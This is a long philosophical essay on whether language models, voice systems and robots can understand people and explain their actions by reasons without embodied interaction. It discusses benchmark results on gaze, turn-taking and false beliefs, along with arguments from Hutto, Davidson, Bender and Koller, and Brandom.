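OLMo 2 reached 80 per cent on a test of grammar after 0.05 per cent of its training text, but needed 12.5 per cent to do better than chance on false beliefs. This is some evidence against Hutto's claim that the pattern of belief, desire and action is simpler than grammar. It suggests that the pattern is harder to extract from words alone than he supposed, and that children may have help from somewhere else. It does not refute him, because every sentence has grammar but few depend on a false belief, and the false-belief test also requires a model to work out who saw what.

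### Is following a story a way of taking part?

Birhane and McGann would probably not accept any of these results as evidence that a model follows stories. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), they take an enactive view, on which language is something people do together. They argue that strong claims for language models mistakenly assume that a language is a complete thing and that enough data can capture it. They compare records of speech and writing to water taken from a river, which is no longer the river however much you take.

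People in conversation constantly check and repair their understanding. In one study that Birhane and McGann cite, people asked for clarification about once every 84 seconds. People also have something at stake. When social media platforms began to filter posts about death, users who needed to discuss it wrote "unalive" instead of "dead", and others in their communities understood them. Birhane and McGann think that a model could copy such a word but would never feel the need to invent one. They also think that language at its simplest is more like an adult's exchanges with a baby who cannot yet speak than like a grammatical sentence. If so, a model trained on text would have started with grammatical sentences instead of those simpler exchanges.

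They extend the argument to reading. Drawing on work by Marco Caracciolo and Karin Kukkonen, they say that becoming involved in a text depends on shared attention, emotional resonance and a feeling for rhythm, most of which leaves no trace in the text. Hutto and Gallagher describe children's engagement with stories in much the same way. If following a story requires all of this, a model trained on text cannot follow one, and it acquires none of the layers.

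In 2008, Hutto and Gallagher claimed only that children could not learn from stories in the normal way without joint attention. A language model does not learn in the normal way, so their claim would imply that it learns nothing about reasons only if there were no other way to learn. Hutto himself suggests that some autistic people memorise explicit rules for understanding others, which suggests there may be another way.

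Following a story can also mean either feeling for its characters or working out what they believe. When you read about the girl and the wolf, you may be afraid for her, and you also work out that she has mistaken the wolf for her grandmother. Birhane and McGann make a good case that a model does not feel for the characters. But explaining an action by reasons requires working out what the person believes, and the test results are relevant to that. Llama could hardly have chosen the right ending 85 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, if it had learned nothing about how stories go.

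Birhane and McGann hold that such comparisons miss the point, because producing fluent text is not the same as taking part in language. That may be true, but their argument is about whether a model is a participant, and we can't use it to predict which explanations a model will get wrong. Some of their evidence is also dated, such as a 2023 finding that over 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes.

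### Traces of conversation

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think that critics underestimate how much writing reveals about the world. People write to explain, persuade and entertain, so it is natural to expect a model that predicts their words to recover some of what they meant and what they were writing about. Models trained only on text do seem to recover some things they have never encountered. For example, they represent colour words in an arrangement that resembles how people perceive colours. A model might similarly learn which feelings are alike, what provokes them and how other people tend to respond.

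In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) even say that language models have a textual body. "Corpus", the usual term for a collection of texts, is Latin for "body". People with bodies produced the texts, and Barandiaran and Almendros think the texts preserve relationships shaped by those people's purposes and experience. A model compresses these relationships and makes them available in conversation, so they call it a "library-that-talks". They acknowledge that this sense of "body" is very different from the usual one, and that embodied theories of mind do not yet account for it.

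They deny that a language model is an agent. They think an agent must produce and sustain itself, have norms or goals that come from doing so, and be the source of its own actions. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. In their view, a language model fails the first two and meets the third only partly. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher's definition of social interaction requires at least two autonomous agents, so if a model is not an agent, talking to one would not qualify, however real the conversation is for the person.

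The text a model is trained on therefore records interaction, much as written notation can record the steps of a waltz. You could learn the order of the steps from the notation, and even spot a mistake, without ever having adjusted to a partner.

Text might teach a model more than how stories go. If so, what the model learns about characters' beliefs may also help it work out what people mean when they talk. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 models on 22 sets of questions about mental states and 16 about what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Models that did better on one kind tended to do better on the other (a correlation of 0.68). This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, but scores on the mental-state questions also predicted scores on the speaker-meaning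 questions better than general language ability did.

The researchers then intervened in 20 of the models. They looked for units, a model's rough equivalent of neurons, that responded differently to passages about minds and to similar passages that weren't about minds. In one passage, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out for a run. The matching passage is about a printed bus timetable that has gone out of date. When the researchers switched off the most responsive units, at most 1 per cent of the total, performance fell on both kinds of question, and slightly more than when they switched off the same number of unresponsive units. General language ability showed no clear decline, but the researchers could not establish that conversation had suffered more than language in general.

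Tsvilodub and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. Switching off some of the same units also impaired performance on an object-tracking task that has nothing to do with minds. The overlap between the two abilities may therefore partly be a way of remembering who and what is where. The units they found using passages about speakers' intentions also did not have the expected effect, which is puzzling.

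If the result holds up, models learn something from text that they can use in conversations as well as in stories, so they acquire slightly more than the narrative layer. But the conversations were all in words, so the result gives no reason to think that models also acquire the skills of the embodied base.

### Does training through dialogue add interaction?

To make a model answer people helpfully, developers typically train it further on examples of good replies and then adjust it towards the replies that people prefer. Van Duijn and others suggested in 2023 that this training resembles the pressure on people to cooperate, since we reward helpful partners and avoid unhelpful ones. A model trained this way might therefore become better at taking another person's perspective.

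Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the idea by comparing models before and after such training. Training to follow instructions improved overall accuracy and slightly reduced the distortion caused by "thinks". It mainly helped with false beliefs in sentences about what the character does. Models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning also did better overall, but the distortion became much worse. Within the OLMo 2 family, further training helped the smaller models somewhat with false beliefs. It mostly made no difference with true beliefs, except that the 32B model became clearly worse. Someone who had become better at taking other people's perspectives should have improved on both.

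Van Dijk and colleagues think dialogue also matters because it lets people talk to a model about what it knows or wants, for instance by asking how strongly it believes something. They add that children learn a word like "look" largely through its effect on other people's attention. When a toddler says "look" and her father turns his head, she learns from his response while they are still playing.

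A language model usually learns and converses at different times. When it trains on example replies, nobody is there to respond. In a live conversation the user does respond, and the model can take that into account in its next reply, but its parameters don't change. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about models that act on computers. The results of these models' actions reach them mostly as more text, and change the models themselves only if developers use the record for further training. Training through dialogue therefore adds feedback about conversation, but much less of the moment-to-moment exchange that Gallagher thinks infants learn from.

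Researchers could learn more about what each kind of text contributes by leaving it out of training. Van Dijk and colleagues describe experiments that remove a grammatical construction from the training text to see whether language models can master it anyway. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest doing the same with stories in the standard false-belief format. Researchers could also train otherwise similar models without any stories, without conversations, or without descriptions of faces and gestures, and then have each explain why people did various things. If Hutto is right that the pattern of reasons comes from stories, the model trained without them should do worst. If leaving out faces and gestures did as much damage, the explanations would depend on what writing preserves of the embodied base.

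## Do voice, video and robot bodies supply what text leaves out?

The leading AI systems of 2026 take in more than text. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash process pictures, other models process and produce speech in real time, and some control robots. These systems are usually still built around a language model, with extra components that convert images or sound into a form it can use alongside words. A system that takes in sound can process an impatient woman's tone of voice instead of relying on a novelist's description of it.

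### What would count as a start?

According to interaction theory, the embodied base consists largely of things people do with each other, so a camera and a microphone are not enough to give it to an AI system. The studies of infants suggest that a system would have begun to acquire this base if it could time its responses to another person, adjust as her behavior changed, follow and direct her gaze, and notice whether they were both attending to the same thing.

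An AI would not need a human body to interact with people and share attention with them. Two people on the phone can take turns and adjust to each other, and blind children learn to share attention through sound and touch.

Models learn about sights and sounds mostly from recordings of other people. A film of two people talking preserves much that a transcript loses, including how long someone hesitated before saying yes, but it cannot show what would have happened if the model had done something. A model that learns only from recordings may learn what an answer looks like from thousands of films of mothers answering their babies, but nobody in the films responds to the model. It is always in the same position as Murray and Trevarthen's babies when they faced a recorded mother.

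How much this matters depends on what children get from interaction. If they mainly get evidence about how people behave, as Gopnik would say, then enough recordings might replace it, but if they get a skill, recordings are a poor substitute for practice. Someone who had only watched films of waltzes would know more than someone who had only read the notation, but would still dance badly with a partner.

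### Following a gaze

To share attention with someone, you usually have to know what she is looking at. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell this from 1,360 photographs of a man at a table, looking at one of two to four objects. The models had to pick the object from a list. GPT-5.2 was right 64 per cent of the time with two objects, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and 31 per cent of the time with four, where guessing would give 25 per cent. In a pilot study with similar photographs, 59 people scored 94 per cent with two objects and 76 per cent with four.

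In some photographs, the man's head pointed at one object while his eyes were on another. When there were at least three objects, GPT-5.2 chose the one his head pointed at more often than the one he was looking at. When he moved only his eyes, its answers did not follow his gaze. Sharper images made no difference. Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is the training data, because few of its pictures show the eyes clearly and people's heads usually point roughly where they are looking. After they trained a specialised gaze model on some of their own photographs, its accuracy when head and eyes pointed at different objects rose from 16 to 34 per cent. They had told the general models to answer immediately, so GPT-5.2 might have done better with time to reason.

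Newer models have also had trouble with gaze. In *LookAnything* (November 2026), Tang, Zhou and colleagues tested 33 general models on more ordinary pictures. On multiple-choice questions about what someone was looking at, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 61 per cent right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 51 per cent. A much smaller model that the team had trained on about 300,000 questions about gaze got 76 per cent, but it had an advantage because its training questions came from many of the same picture collections as the test and had the same formats. The team did not test people for comparison.

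The general models came much closer to the small model when judging whether someone was making eye contact with the person wearing the camera. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 82 and the small model 85. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) similarly reports that general models were far behind specialised ones at locating exactly where someone was looking, but much closer at telling whether people were looking at each other or at the same thing. General models may therefore detect that two people are sharing attention without identifying what they are attending to.

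The small model learned from labelled pictures, much as Corkum and Moore's infants learned from rewards, so its success suggests that following a gaze in a picture doesn't require interaction. For the model, as for those infants, following a gaze is only part of sharing attention. Tang and colleagues put their model on a humanoid robot, which marked what people in a shopping scene were looking at and whether they were looking at the robot. This demonstrated locating gaze, but didn't measure whether the robot could get someone to look at a thing or notice whether she had, which Liszkowski's twelve-month-olds seemed to care about.

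### Watching other people interact

The clearest evidence that sound supplies something missing from text comes from *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half the pairs already knew each other. Because every pair answered the same kind of question, their words revealed little about which pairs knew each other, and observers had to judge from how they talked and behaved. Roughly 90 people judged each kind of material, each seeing a third of the pairs. The researchers also tested models from seven companies.

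| Material | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50% | 51% | 56% |
| Sound | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Sound and picture | 61% | 72% | 67% |

Neither people nor models reliably beat chance when they had only the transcript, but both did when they had sound. A version of Gemini Pro had the best score with sound alone, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score with sound and video. These scores slightly overstate the models' ability, because the researchers used the same 96 clips to pick the best of several models.

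Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 92 per cent of the strangers but only 42 per cent of the pairs who knew each other, because it tended to answer "strangers", whereas people made both kinds of mistake about equally often. Girard and colleagues conclude that people use what they see to improve on what they hear, and that the strongest models do not. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence about models is thin. Adding the picture raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by three points and lowered Gemini Pro's by nine. With only 96 clips, the difference between the best model and the crowd could be due to chance.

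Recognising hesitation or scepticism is closer to what Gallagher means by perceiving another person's state of mind. In *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026), trained raters marked ten such signals in videos of conversations. Models then tried to find the signals in clips of 5 to 20 seconds, with partial credit for near misses. The best of the leading general models, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9 out of 100. Five trained raters who saw only isolated clips of the same kind averaged 38.9 on a smaller set.

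Ravi and colleagues decline to rank people and models on these figures. The correct answers came from pooling several raters who had seen the surrounding conversation, so a single rater with a short clip was at a disadvantage. The answers also record what observers perceived, which may differ from what the speakers felt. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a system must have interacted with people before it can recognise their hesitation about as well as a trained onlooker. The models did learn from labels and descriptions by people who had interacted all their lives, which means that people can pass on some of what they gained from interaction.

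Both the models and the raters watched from outside, which is a special case in interaction theory. These tests therefore provide more evidence about direct perception than about primary intersubjectivity.

### Taking turns in live speech

A voice model in a conversation has to decide when to speak. People are very good at this. In *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) studied 30 hours of conversation between voice actors. When one person took over smoothly from another, the new speaker typically began 151 milliseconds before the other had finished, which requires anticipating the end of the other person's turn.

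Jiang and colleagues then played one side of each conversation to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and let it take the other. It responded to 66 per cent of turn ends, typically 1.2 seconds after the speaker finished, though some of that delay came from the network. It almost never spoke during a pause in the middle of someone's turn.

It may just have been slow. Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, tested voice systems on 300 pauses from unscripted conversations. In each, the speaker stopped, usually for about a second, and then went on, while the listener stayed silent. GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice stayed silent at no more than 2 per cent of these pauses. They usually spoke after the person had resumed, and Jiang's team did not count such late replies as speaking during the pause.

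In these systems, a separate detector determines when the person has finished. For GPT Realtime, it triggered a reply after 300 or 500 milliseconds of silence. When Bastani and Modarressi used a detector that also uses the person's words, GPT Realtime still spoke at 95 per cent of the pauses tested. The pauses were chosen as hard cases, where it was tempting to speak, but the human listeners had stayed silent at all of them.

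Two smaller models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, can listen while they speak and have no separate detector. Moshi stayed silent at 39 per cent of the pauses and PersonaPlex at 22 per cent. Moshi's silence was not necessarily a response to the pauses, because in Jiang's test it responded to only 23 per cent of turn ends and increasingly fell silent during long sessions.

Sometimes a listener should speak before the other person has finished. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) played monologues to full-duplex speech models. In some, the speaker made a false claim or mentioned being about to do something dangerous. The models were hardly more likely to speak up in these cases than after a neutral remark. When the researchers left ten seconds of silence after the dangerous plan, PersonaPlex always spoke, but only 7 per cent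 of its replies contained a warning. The study had no human comparison. Many people would let a false claim pass, but most would probably say something about the danger.

Delay can also mislead people, as it did in De Jaegher and Di Paolo's example of the video call. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human-Robot Conversation* (2026) gives average delays of about 0.7 seconds for a robot that talked through OpenAI's or Google's live models, and the delays varied a lot. The gaps that Jiang's actors left between turns were typically 0.38 seconds. Designers can partly hide a delay. According to *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), the speech model GPT-Live opens with a filler, much as people do when they say "let me see". In 65 per cent of the replies for which it had to wait for a result, it started talking before the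 result arrived.

Faster systems and better detectors may well solve the timing problem. But these turn-taking tests can't show whether a model and a person adjust to each other, because they used recordings of the person's speech. If Gemini came in a second late, the recording continued as if the reply had been on time. A live speaker might have waited, repeated the question or asked whether anyone was there.

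Researchers could run Murray and Trevarthen's experiment on a voice model. A person would talk to the model live, and then the researchers would switch to recordings of the same person. The recorded words would have to fit the conversation, because a language model could easily detect an irrelevant answer. If the model behaved differently when only the person's timing stopped depending on what it did, that would be evidence of the sensitivity that infants seem to have by about four months.

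### Does a model need something like hunger?

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that better links to the outside world will not be enough, and that AI models also need "internal embodiment", a lasting representation of their own condition. Our bodies keep their temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits, and signals about these affect what we feel, remember and want. Kadambi and colleagues regard such signals as different in kind from sights and sounds, because an organism has to keep them under control to survive.

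Kadambi and colleagues propose giving models variables such as energy, heat stress and arousal. These would change over time and affect which actions were rewarding, and feedback inside the network would let the model monitor and predict them. Researchers could test whether such a model rests or looks for "food" when its energy runs low, even if it has a task to finish. They could also link several models so that one's condition affects another's, and see whether they help each other. Kadambi and colleagues cite simulations in which agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked in this way.

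Kadambi and colleagues base their case partly on current models' poor recognition of human movement. If you attach a dozen lights to a person's joints and film them in the dark, people immediately see a human figure. Gemini 2.0 mistook a still image of this kind for a constellation. Later models recognised the figure, but failed when the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees. This is weak evidence that models need internal states, because the later models improved without having any, and Kadambi and colleagues expect further training to help. The simulations are about helping, which is different from understanding, since a person can understand that someone is hungry and still not give them food.

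The alternative is that it is enough for a system to act, register what changes, and adjust what it does next. In 2001 Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed a theory of this kind about vision, in which seeing consists in knowing how the light reaching your eyes will change as you move. Applied to other people, the idea would be that a robot with nothing like hunger could still learn to understand them through a great deal of practice at handing them things, looking where they look, and finding out how they respond.

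The experiments in which people found each other on a line give this view some support, because the participants could succeed by following a crude rule. But they all had living bodies and a lifetime of dealing with other people, so the experiments don't show that a system without these could learn the same things.

Enactivists would find both proposals inadequate. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in 2009 that connecting a robot's sensing to its acting does not make anything matter to the robot. Adding a variable called "energy" doesn't obviously change this. The designers choose what the number means and what happens when it reaches zero, and they can restart the program, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies.

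The loop seems more likely to be what matters for following a gaze or taking turns, since nobody has shown that these skills depend on bodily needs. It is less clear what would make a robot care whether someone was sharing its interest in a puppet. Simulated hunger might help, but so might rewarding the robot for shared attention. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical robots with people, giving only one internal states such as simulated hunger, and comparing how well they learn to tell what people are trying to do.

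### When only one side is alive

Even if a robot eventually did all of this well, its exchanges with people would not be social interaction as De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher define it. A robot body doesn't make a language model autonomous in their sense, because the robot's processes don't keep it in existence as a living body's do.

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, looks for a position between treating AI as something like a person and treating it as a mere tool. He calls language models "linguistic enactors" that take part in how people make sense of things by responding in language. He contrasts this with the bodily coupling between human partners. In his view, a model can become part of how a person thinks and acts, and can change her goals as well as help her reach them. He also discusses warnings that this can work against her, for example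 when a company designs a system to serve the company's interests.

This is a good description of what can happen to the person. Someone who talks through a difficult decision with a model may reach a conclusion that was in neither her first thoughts nor the model's first reply, much as two people might. But on Noller's account the model extends human agency, so he doesn't show that two parties are making sense of the situation together. Voice models also blur his contrast between language and bodily coupling, because a person who talks to one adjusts her pauses and tone of voice as well as her words.

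The definition has the odd consequence that someone can do everything she would do in a social interaction without being in one. For example, a woman on the phone might mistake a voice model for a person. They might both start to speak, both stop, and both start again, like the two people blocking each other in the corridor. Enactivists have to say that this is not a social interaction. They can reasonably accept this, since people can be wrong about whom they are dealing with, as when someone says "excuse me" to a shop-window dummy.

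Whether or not the exchange fits the definition, either side might learn from it. A child could practise taking turns with a voice system that times its replies well. The system could also learn from the child, if its developers later trained it on records of the conversations. It would then learn how people responded to what it did, which it could never learn from recordings of people interacting with each other.

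## Can actions be explained by reasons without the embodied base?

Suppose that Ruth, usually the most patient person in her office, walks out of a budget meeting. Omar, who was sitting opposite her, saw her look at her phone and turn pale a few seconds before her manager mentioned her project. A language model has only the transcript, which shows that the manager had just given the project to another team and that Ruth said only "Sorry, I have to go."

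If you ask Omar or the model why Ruth left, you might want a reason that would make sense of her leaving, or you might want her actual reason. There is also the wider practice of asking people for their reasons and answering for your own. The embodied base might matter much more for some of these three than for others.

### What happened to Ruth

The model can easily produce a reason, perhaps that Ruth was hurt at losing the project and didn't want her colleagues to notice. Hutto points out that such an explanation also implies a ranking of desires, since someone who leaves a party over an insult wants to avoid insults more than he wants whatever else the party offers. Ruth, likewise, must have wanted to leave the room more than she wanted to argue for her project. The model can add this ranking too. Omar might have suggested the same reason without having seen anything, as might a novelist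 who had made Ruth up.

Finding her actual reason is harder. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that you can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Ruth was hurt and wanted to hide it, but left because her son's school had sent a message that he had broken his arm. The model's suggestion then makes sense, and mentions a belief and a desire that she had, but it is still wrong. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to leave. A rough test is whether she would have stayed if the message had not come.

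Sometimes there may be no such reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book in which Carruthers argues that beliefs and desires are poor explanations of habits, fast skilled actions and many emotional reactions. If Ruth had burst into tears and fled before she could think, "I just had to get out" might be the best explanation anyone could give, and any neat belief and desire in a model's explanation would be fabricated.

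The next day, the manager asks Ruth why she left. She tells him about the arm, he says she could have told them, and she says she didn't trust herself to speak. He accepts this, but they both now expect her to say something next time. If Omar told everyone at lunch that she had stormed out over the project, he owes her a correction. The model will probably withdraw its explanation too if someone tells it about the arm, but it is much less clear whether it has then answered for a mistake.

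### The usual way to learn

Interaction theorists can safely say that people normally learn to explain actions by reasons through bodily engagement with others. But just as some babies walk without ever crawling, a system with a different history might acquire the same skill without such engagement.

Hutto himself gives this idea some support. He argues against theory theorists that a child who learns the framework of beliefs and desires from stories can apply it to new cases just as powerfully as if it came from a built-in theory. If the source of the framework doesn't affect how well the child can apply it, it is hard to see why it should matter whether a learner heard the stories from a parent or was trained on them.

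Birhane and McGann compare treating the output of language models as human language to treating an Airbus as a guide to how hummingbirds fly. This is a fair warning against using models to explain how people learn. But an Airbus does fly without having developed as a bird does, so the comparison leaves open whether a model could explain actions by reasons without the bodily engagement through which people may learn to do so.

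People probably do normally learn to explain actions by reasons through bodily engagement with others. But this counts against a system that learned differently only if the skill requires something that only such engagement can provide.

### What "want" and "afraid" mean

Words might depend on bodily engagement with others for their meaning. When a toddler sees a large dog and grabs her father's leg, he may say "You're afraid of the dog." She feels the fear, he can see it in her face and grip, and they are both looking at the dog. Someone who had met the word "afraid" only in print might learn to use it correctly without meaning anything by it.

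Davidson's triangulation is the best-known philosophical argument for a view like this. In a passage quoted in James's *Triangulating Triangulation*, Davidson describes a three-way relation in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. This is like teaching a word by pointing, except that Davidson thinks the exchange itself gives the word its content, rather than helping the learner grasp a meaning that already exists.

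Davidson wanted triangulation to explain what a thought is about. When the toddler says "dog", the causes of her saying it include the dog, the light reflected from it and the activity in her eyes. On Davidson's account, she is talking about the dog and not the light because her father's response also has a chain of causes, and the two chains meet at the dog. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* explains that, for Davidson, communication would be impossible without basic cases like this one, in which people talk about something in front of them.

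He also used the idea to explain how anyone comes to have the concept of belief. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. To have the concept of belief, you must understand that there is a way things are, whatever anyone believes, so that a belief can be wrong.
2. To understand this, you must have something in your experience to which you could apply the idea of error.
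3. Only communication provides this, because it puts you in touch with someone who may see the same world differently.
4. So you can have the concept of belief only if you share a language with someone and have communicated with them.

Davidson compares a creature without language to a man bolted to the ground. The man can't move to a second position and triangulate, so he can't work out how far away many things are. Davidson thinks the man could not even make sense of the question. If Davidson is right, someone who had never communicated could not explain Ruth's leaving by what she believed.

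Ludwig replies that you can get a second point of view by waiting. For example, you see what looks like a man standing on a hillside, walk towards it for two minutes, and find a small withered tree. You now have a use for the idea that you were wrong, though nobody has spoken to you. Ludwig also asks why communication must actually have taken place. We find out which concepts someone has by looking at what she can do with them, not at how she acquired them. He does not claim to have settled this point, but Davidson's argument needs an answer to it.

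Ludwig also thinks triangulation does little to explain what thoughts are about. The father's and daughter's responses share many causes, including the dog's bark, its front half and the owner who brought it to the park, so the point where the causal chains meet is not obviously the dog.

Even if Davidson were right, his argument would require communication about a shared object, which doesn't always involve a face or a voice. A programmer and a language model discussing a faulty line of code both respond to the code and to each other's responses. People disagree about whether the model's part in this amounts to thought, but the exchange has the two parties and the shared object that make up the triangle. A similar triangle is much harder to find for Ruth's fear, because a model can't observe it and has only descriptions of it. Triangulation therefore supports the embodied base best for words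 like "afraid", which people learn to apply partly from how others look and sound.

### Can a model trained on text refer to fear?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any word means. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is what the speaker is using the words to convey. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so they think a model has nothing to learn the relation from.

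They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. And when she is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help her.

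This soon failed as a prediction about models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, but they recognized that good answers do not remove the worry. Even if nobody ever detected the octopus, its signals might still mean something only to the person reading them. The octopus would be like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each unknown word leads only to other unknown words and never to the things they refer to.

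Coelho Mollo and Millière think the way out of the dictionary is reference, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. In a 2026 post with the same title as their paper, they give two conditions for it. The representation must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have kept it because it carried that information. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they respond to edges and evolution preserved them for doing so.

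They think a model trained on text can meet both conditions. The people who wrote the text live in the world, so what they write carries information about it. You have probably never handled enriched uranium, but you can think about it thanks to people who have. Developers then train models further to answer accurately, which favours internal states that help a model get the facts right.

If this view is correct, a system does not need a body to refer to things, and having one would not be enough. The thought experiment behind it involves an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. The model would connect the word "dog" with barking, fur and the movements of throwing a ball. But it would have learned all this from other people's dealings with dogs, as a text-trained model does.

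Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the right issue but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes whatever reference a model has as derivative, because it comes from what people do in the world and reaches the model only through their language. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relying on others for all of your contact with the world differs substantially from relying on them for some of it. Someone who has never handled uranium, for example, relies on others for contact with it but has handled other metals.

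Reasons are also harder to check than facts, and training for accuracy works if somebody can check the answers. A person rating a model's replies can look up the capital of France, but someone rating an explanation of why Ruth left can usually judge only whether it is plausible. Training on such ratings would favour states that help the model give plausible reasons, and these may not be the states that track what people actually feared or wanted. Memoirs and court cases offer some help, because they sometimes describe what a person did and establish the reason later. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the content of a model's states may not match human concepts. A state that seems to stand for fear might instead stand for what people would accept as fear.

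People very probably gave "afraid" its meaning through the kind of life they share, which includes having bodies. But none of these arguments shows that each person or system that uses the word must have learned it that way. To suggest that Ruth was afraid for her son, you need to know what frightens parents and what they do about it, and people have often written about both. Somebody who had never been afraid would miss part of her experience, but could still see why it mattered more to her than the meeting.

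### Which reason was it?

More than one reason often fits what a person did, and a look or a pause may distinguish between them. Only Omar knows that Ruth turned pale before her manager mentioned the project. In *FriendBench*, hearing the voices helped both people and models. So there is a good case that bodily engagement supplies evidence about which reason someone acted on.

Omar could easily have been misled, though. If he had looked up only when Ruth stood, he would have seen a tense face just after the announcement and thought she was angry about it. The transcript might also contain something he had forgotten, such as Ruth saying an hour earlier that her son had a football match and that she was keeping her phone on. A model that processes every line might infer more from this remark than someone who was distracted when she made it.

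The problem with the case for the embodied base is that it concerns who has the evidence, not who learned to understand people through bodily interaction. A man who has spent his life among other people but missed this meeting is not much better off with the transcript than the model is. If the model had a video of the meeting and could read Ruth's messages, it might do better than Omar. Other people's bodies are an important source of evidence, but the explainer's own bodily history matters only if the evidence is useless without it. Models can already detect hesitation in short videos about as well as trained onlookers do, which suggests that at least some of this evidence is useful without that history.

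Hutto would tell both Omar and the model to stop guessing and ask Ruth. He adds that people fit their explanations to the person who is asking. If the manager's real worry is that she is about to resign, Ruth may notice and tell him she isn't. A system that has only a transcript can't ask her, but one that could write to her could.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan made a related point about early chatbots. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can go and look, consult a book, or argue with someone who disagrees. A simple question-answering system could do none of these things, so Shanahan thought it could not take a full part in talk about what is true. He added that a system with more to it than a language model might be different. Many systems can now search for information and write to people, so this limit applies to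 particular systems rather than to every system trained on text.

Even Ruth's answer may not settle the question, as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings showed. If she might be lying, watching her face as she answers may help a little, though people are not very good at spotting lies this way.

Researchers could measure what each kind of evidence adds by giving people reasons to leave a group discussion. Over a series of discussions, they could randomly assign participants to receive a message that their taxi had come, a dismissive remark from someone, or both. With random assignment, they would know, at least on average, what had made people leave. They could then show observers a transcript, a sound recording or a video, and compare how often people and models picked the right reason.

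### Holding people to their reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains that you become responsible for justifying what you have said, and that you may be entitled to say it if you have a good enough reason. When Ruth tells her manager why she left, she commits herself to the claims that the school sent a message and that a broken arm is worth leaving for, and the manager can challenge either. Brandom thinks that language depends on people keeping track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which he calls keeping score. He describes the whole practice as a game of giving and asking for reasons.

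The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that folk psychology regulates people as well as describing them. When a mother asks her son why he hit his sister, she wants to know, but she is also teaching him to account for what he does. Children who expect to have to explain themselves gradually come to act in ways they can explain. Once Ruth has told her manager that she will say something next time, she has a reason to do so. If McGeer is right, we can predict each other partly because we try to live up to the explanations we give. That effort would also make people easier to predict for a system that only predicted them and did not try to live up to explanations of its own.

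Neither Brandom nor McGeer has yet given us a reason to bring in the embodied base. To get one, we need to add that nobody can hold you to anything unless you have something to lose, and that people first become able to hold each other to things through faces, voices and touch. Birhane and McGann come close to saying this. They think people speak to manage tensions in activities they share, and do so as vulnerable bodies for whom things can go badly. Ruth may blush when she apologises, and she would mind if her colleagues stopped trusting her.

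But an insurance company can give its reasons for refusing a claim, and a court can hold it to them, although the company has no body. A defender of the embodied base will rightly say that the company is made up of people, who grew up in families and can lose their jobs. Still, the example shows that something can answer for a reason without having the embodied base itself, so long as people who do have it are responsible for it. A language model is currently in a similar position, except that it does not itself answer for anything. If a model convinced the manager that Ruth had stormed out over the project, and he disciplined her for it, she would complain about him or about the company that supplied the model.

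Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that all conversations between people and language models are one-sided, however capable the model, in that the people decide whether the model's output is correct and bear the responsibility for using it. He says that being committed to something means being in a position where others can challenge you and make you bear the consequences, and that no behaviour could prove a system is in that position. He discusses experiments by Jack Lindsey, who planted concepts in models' internal activity and tested whether the models reported them. They sometimes did, but unreliably. Fenoglio thinks even reliable reports would not be commitments.

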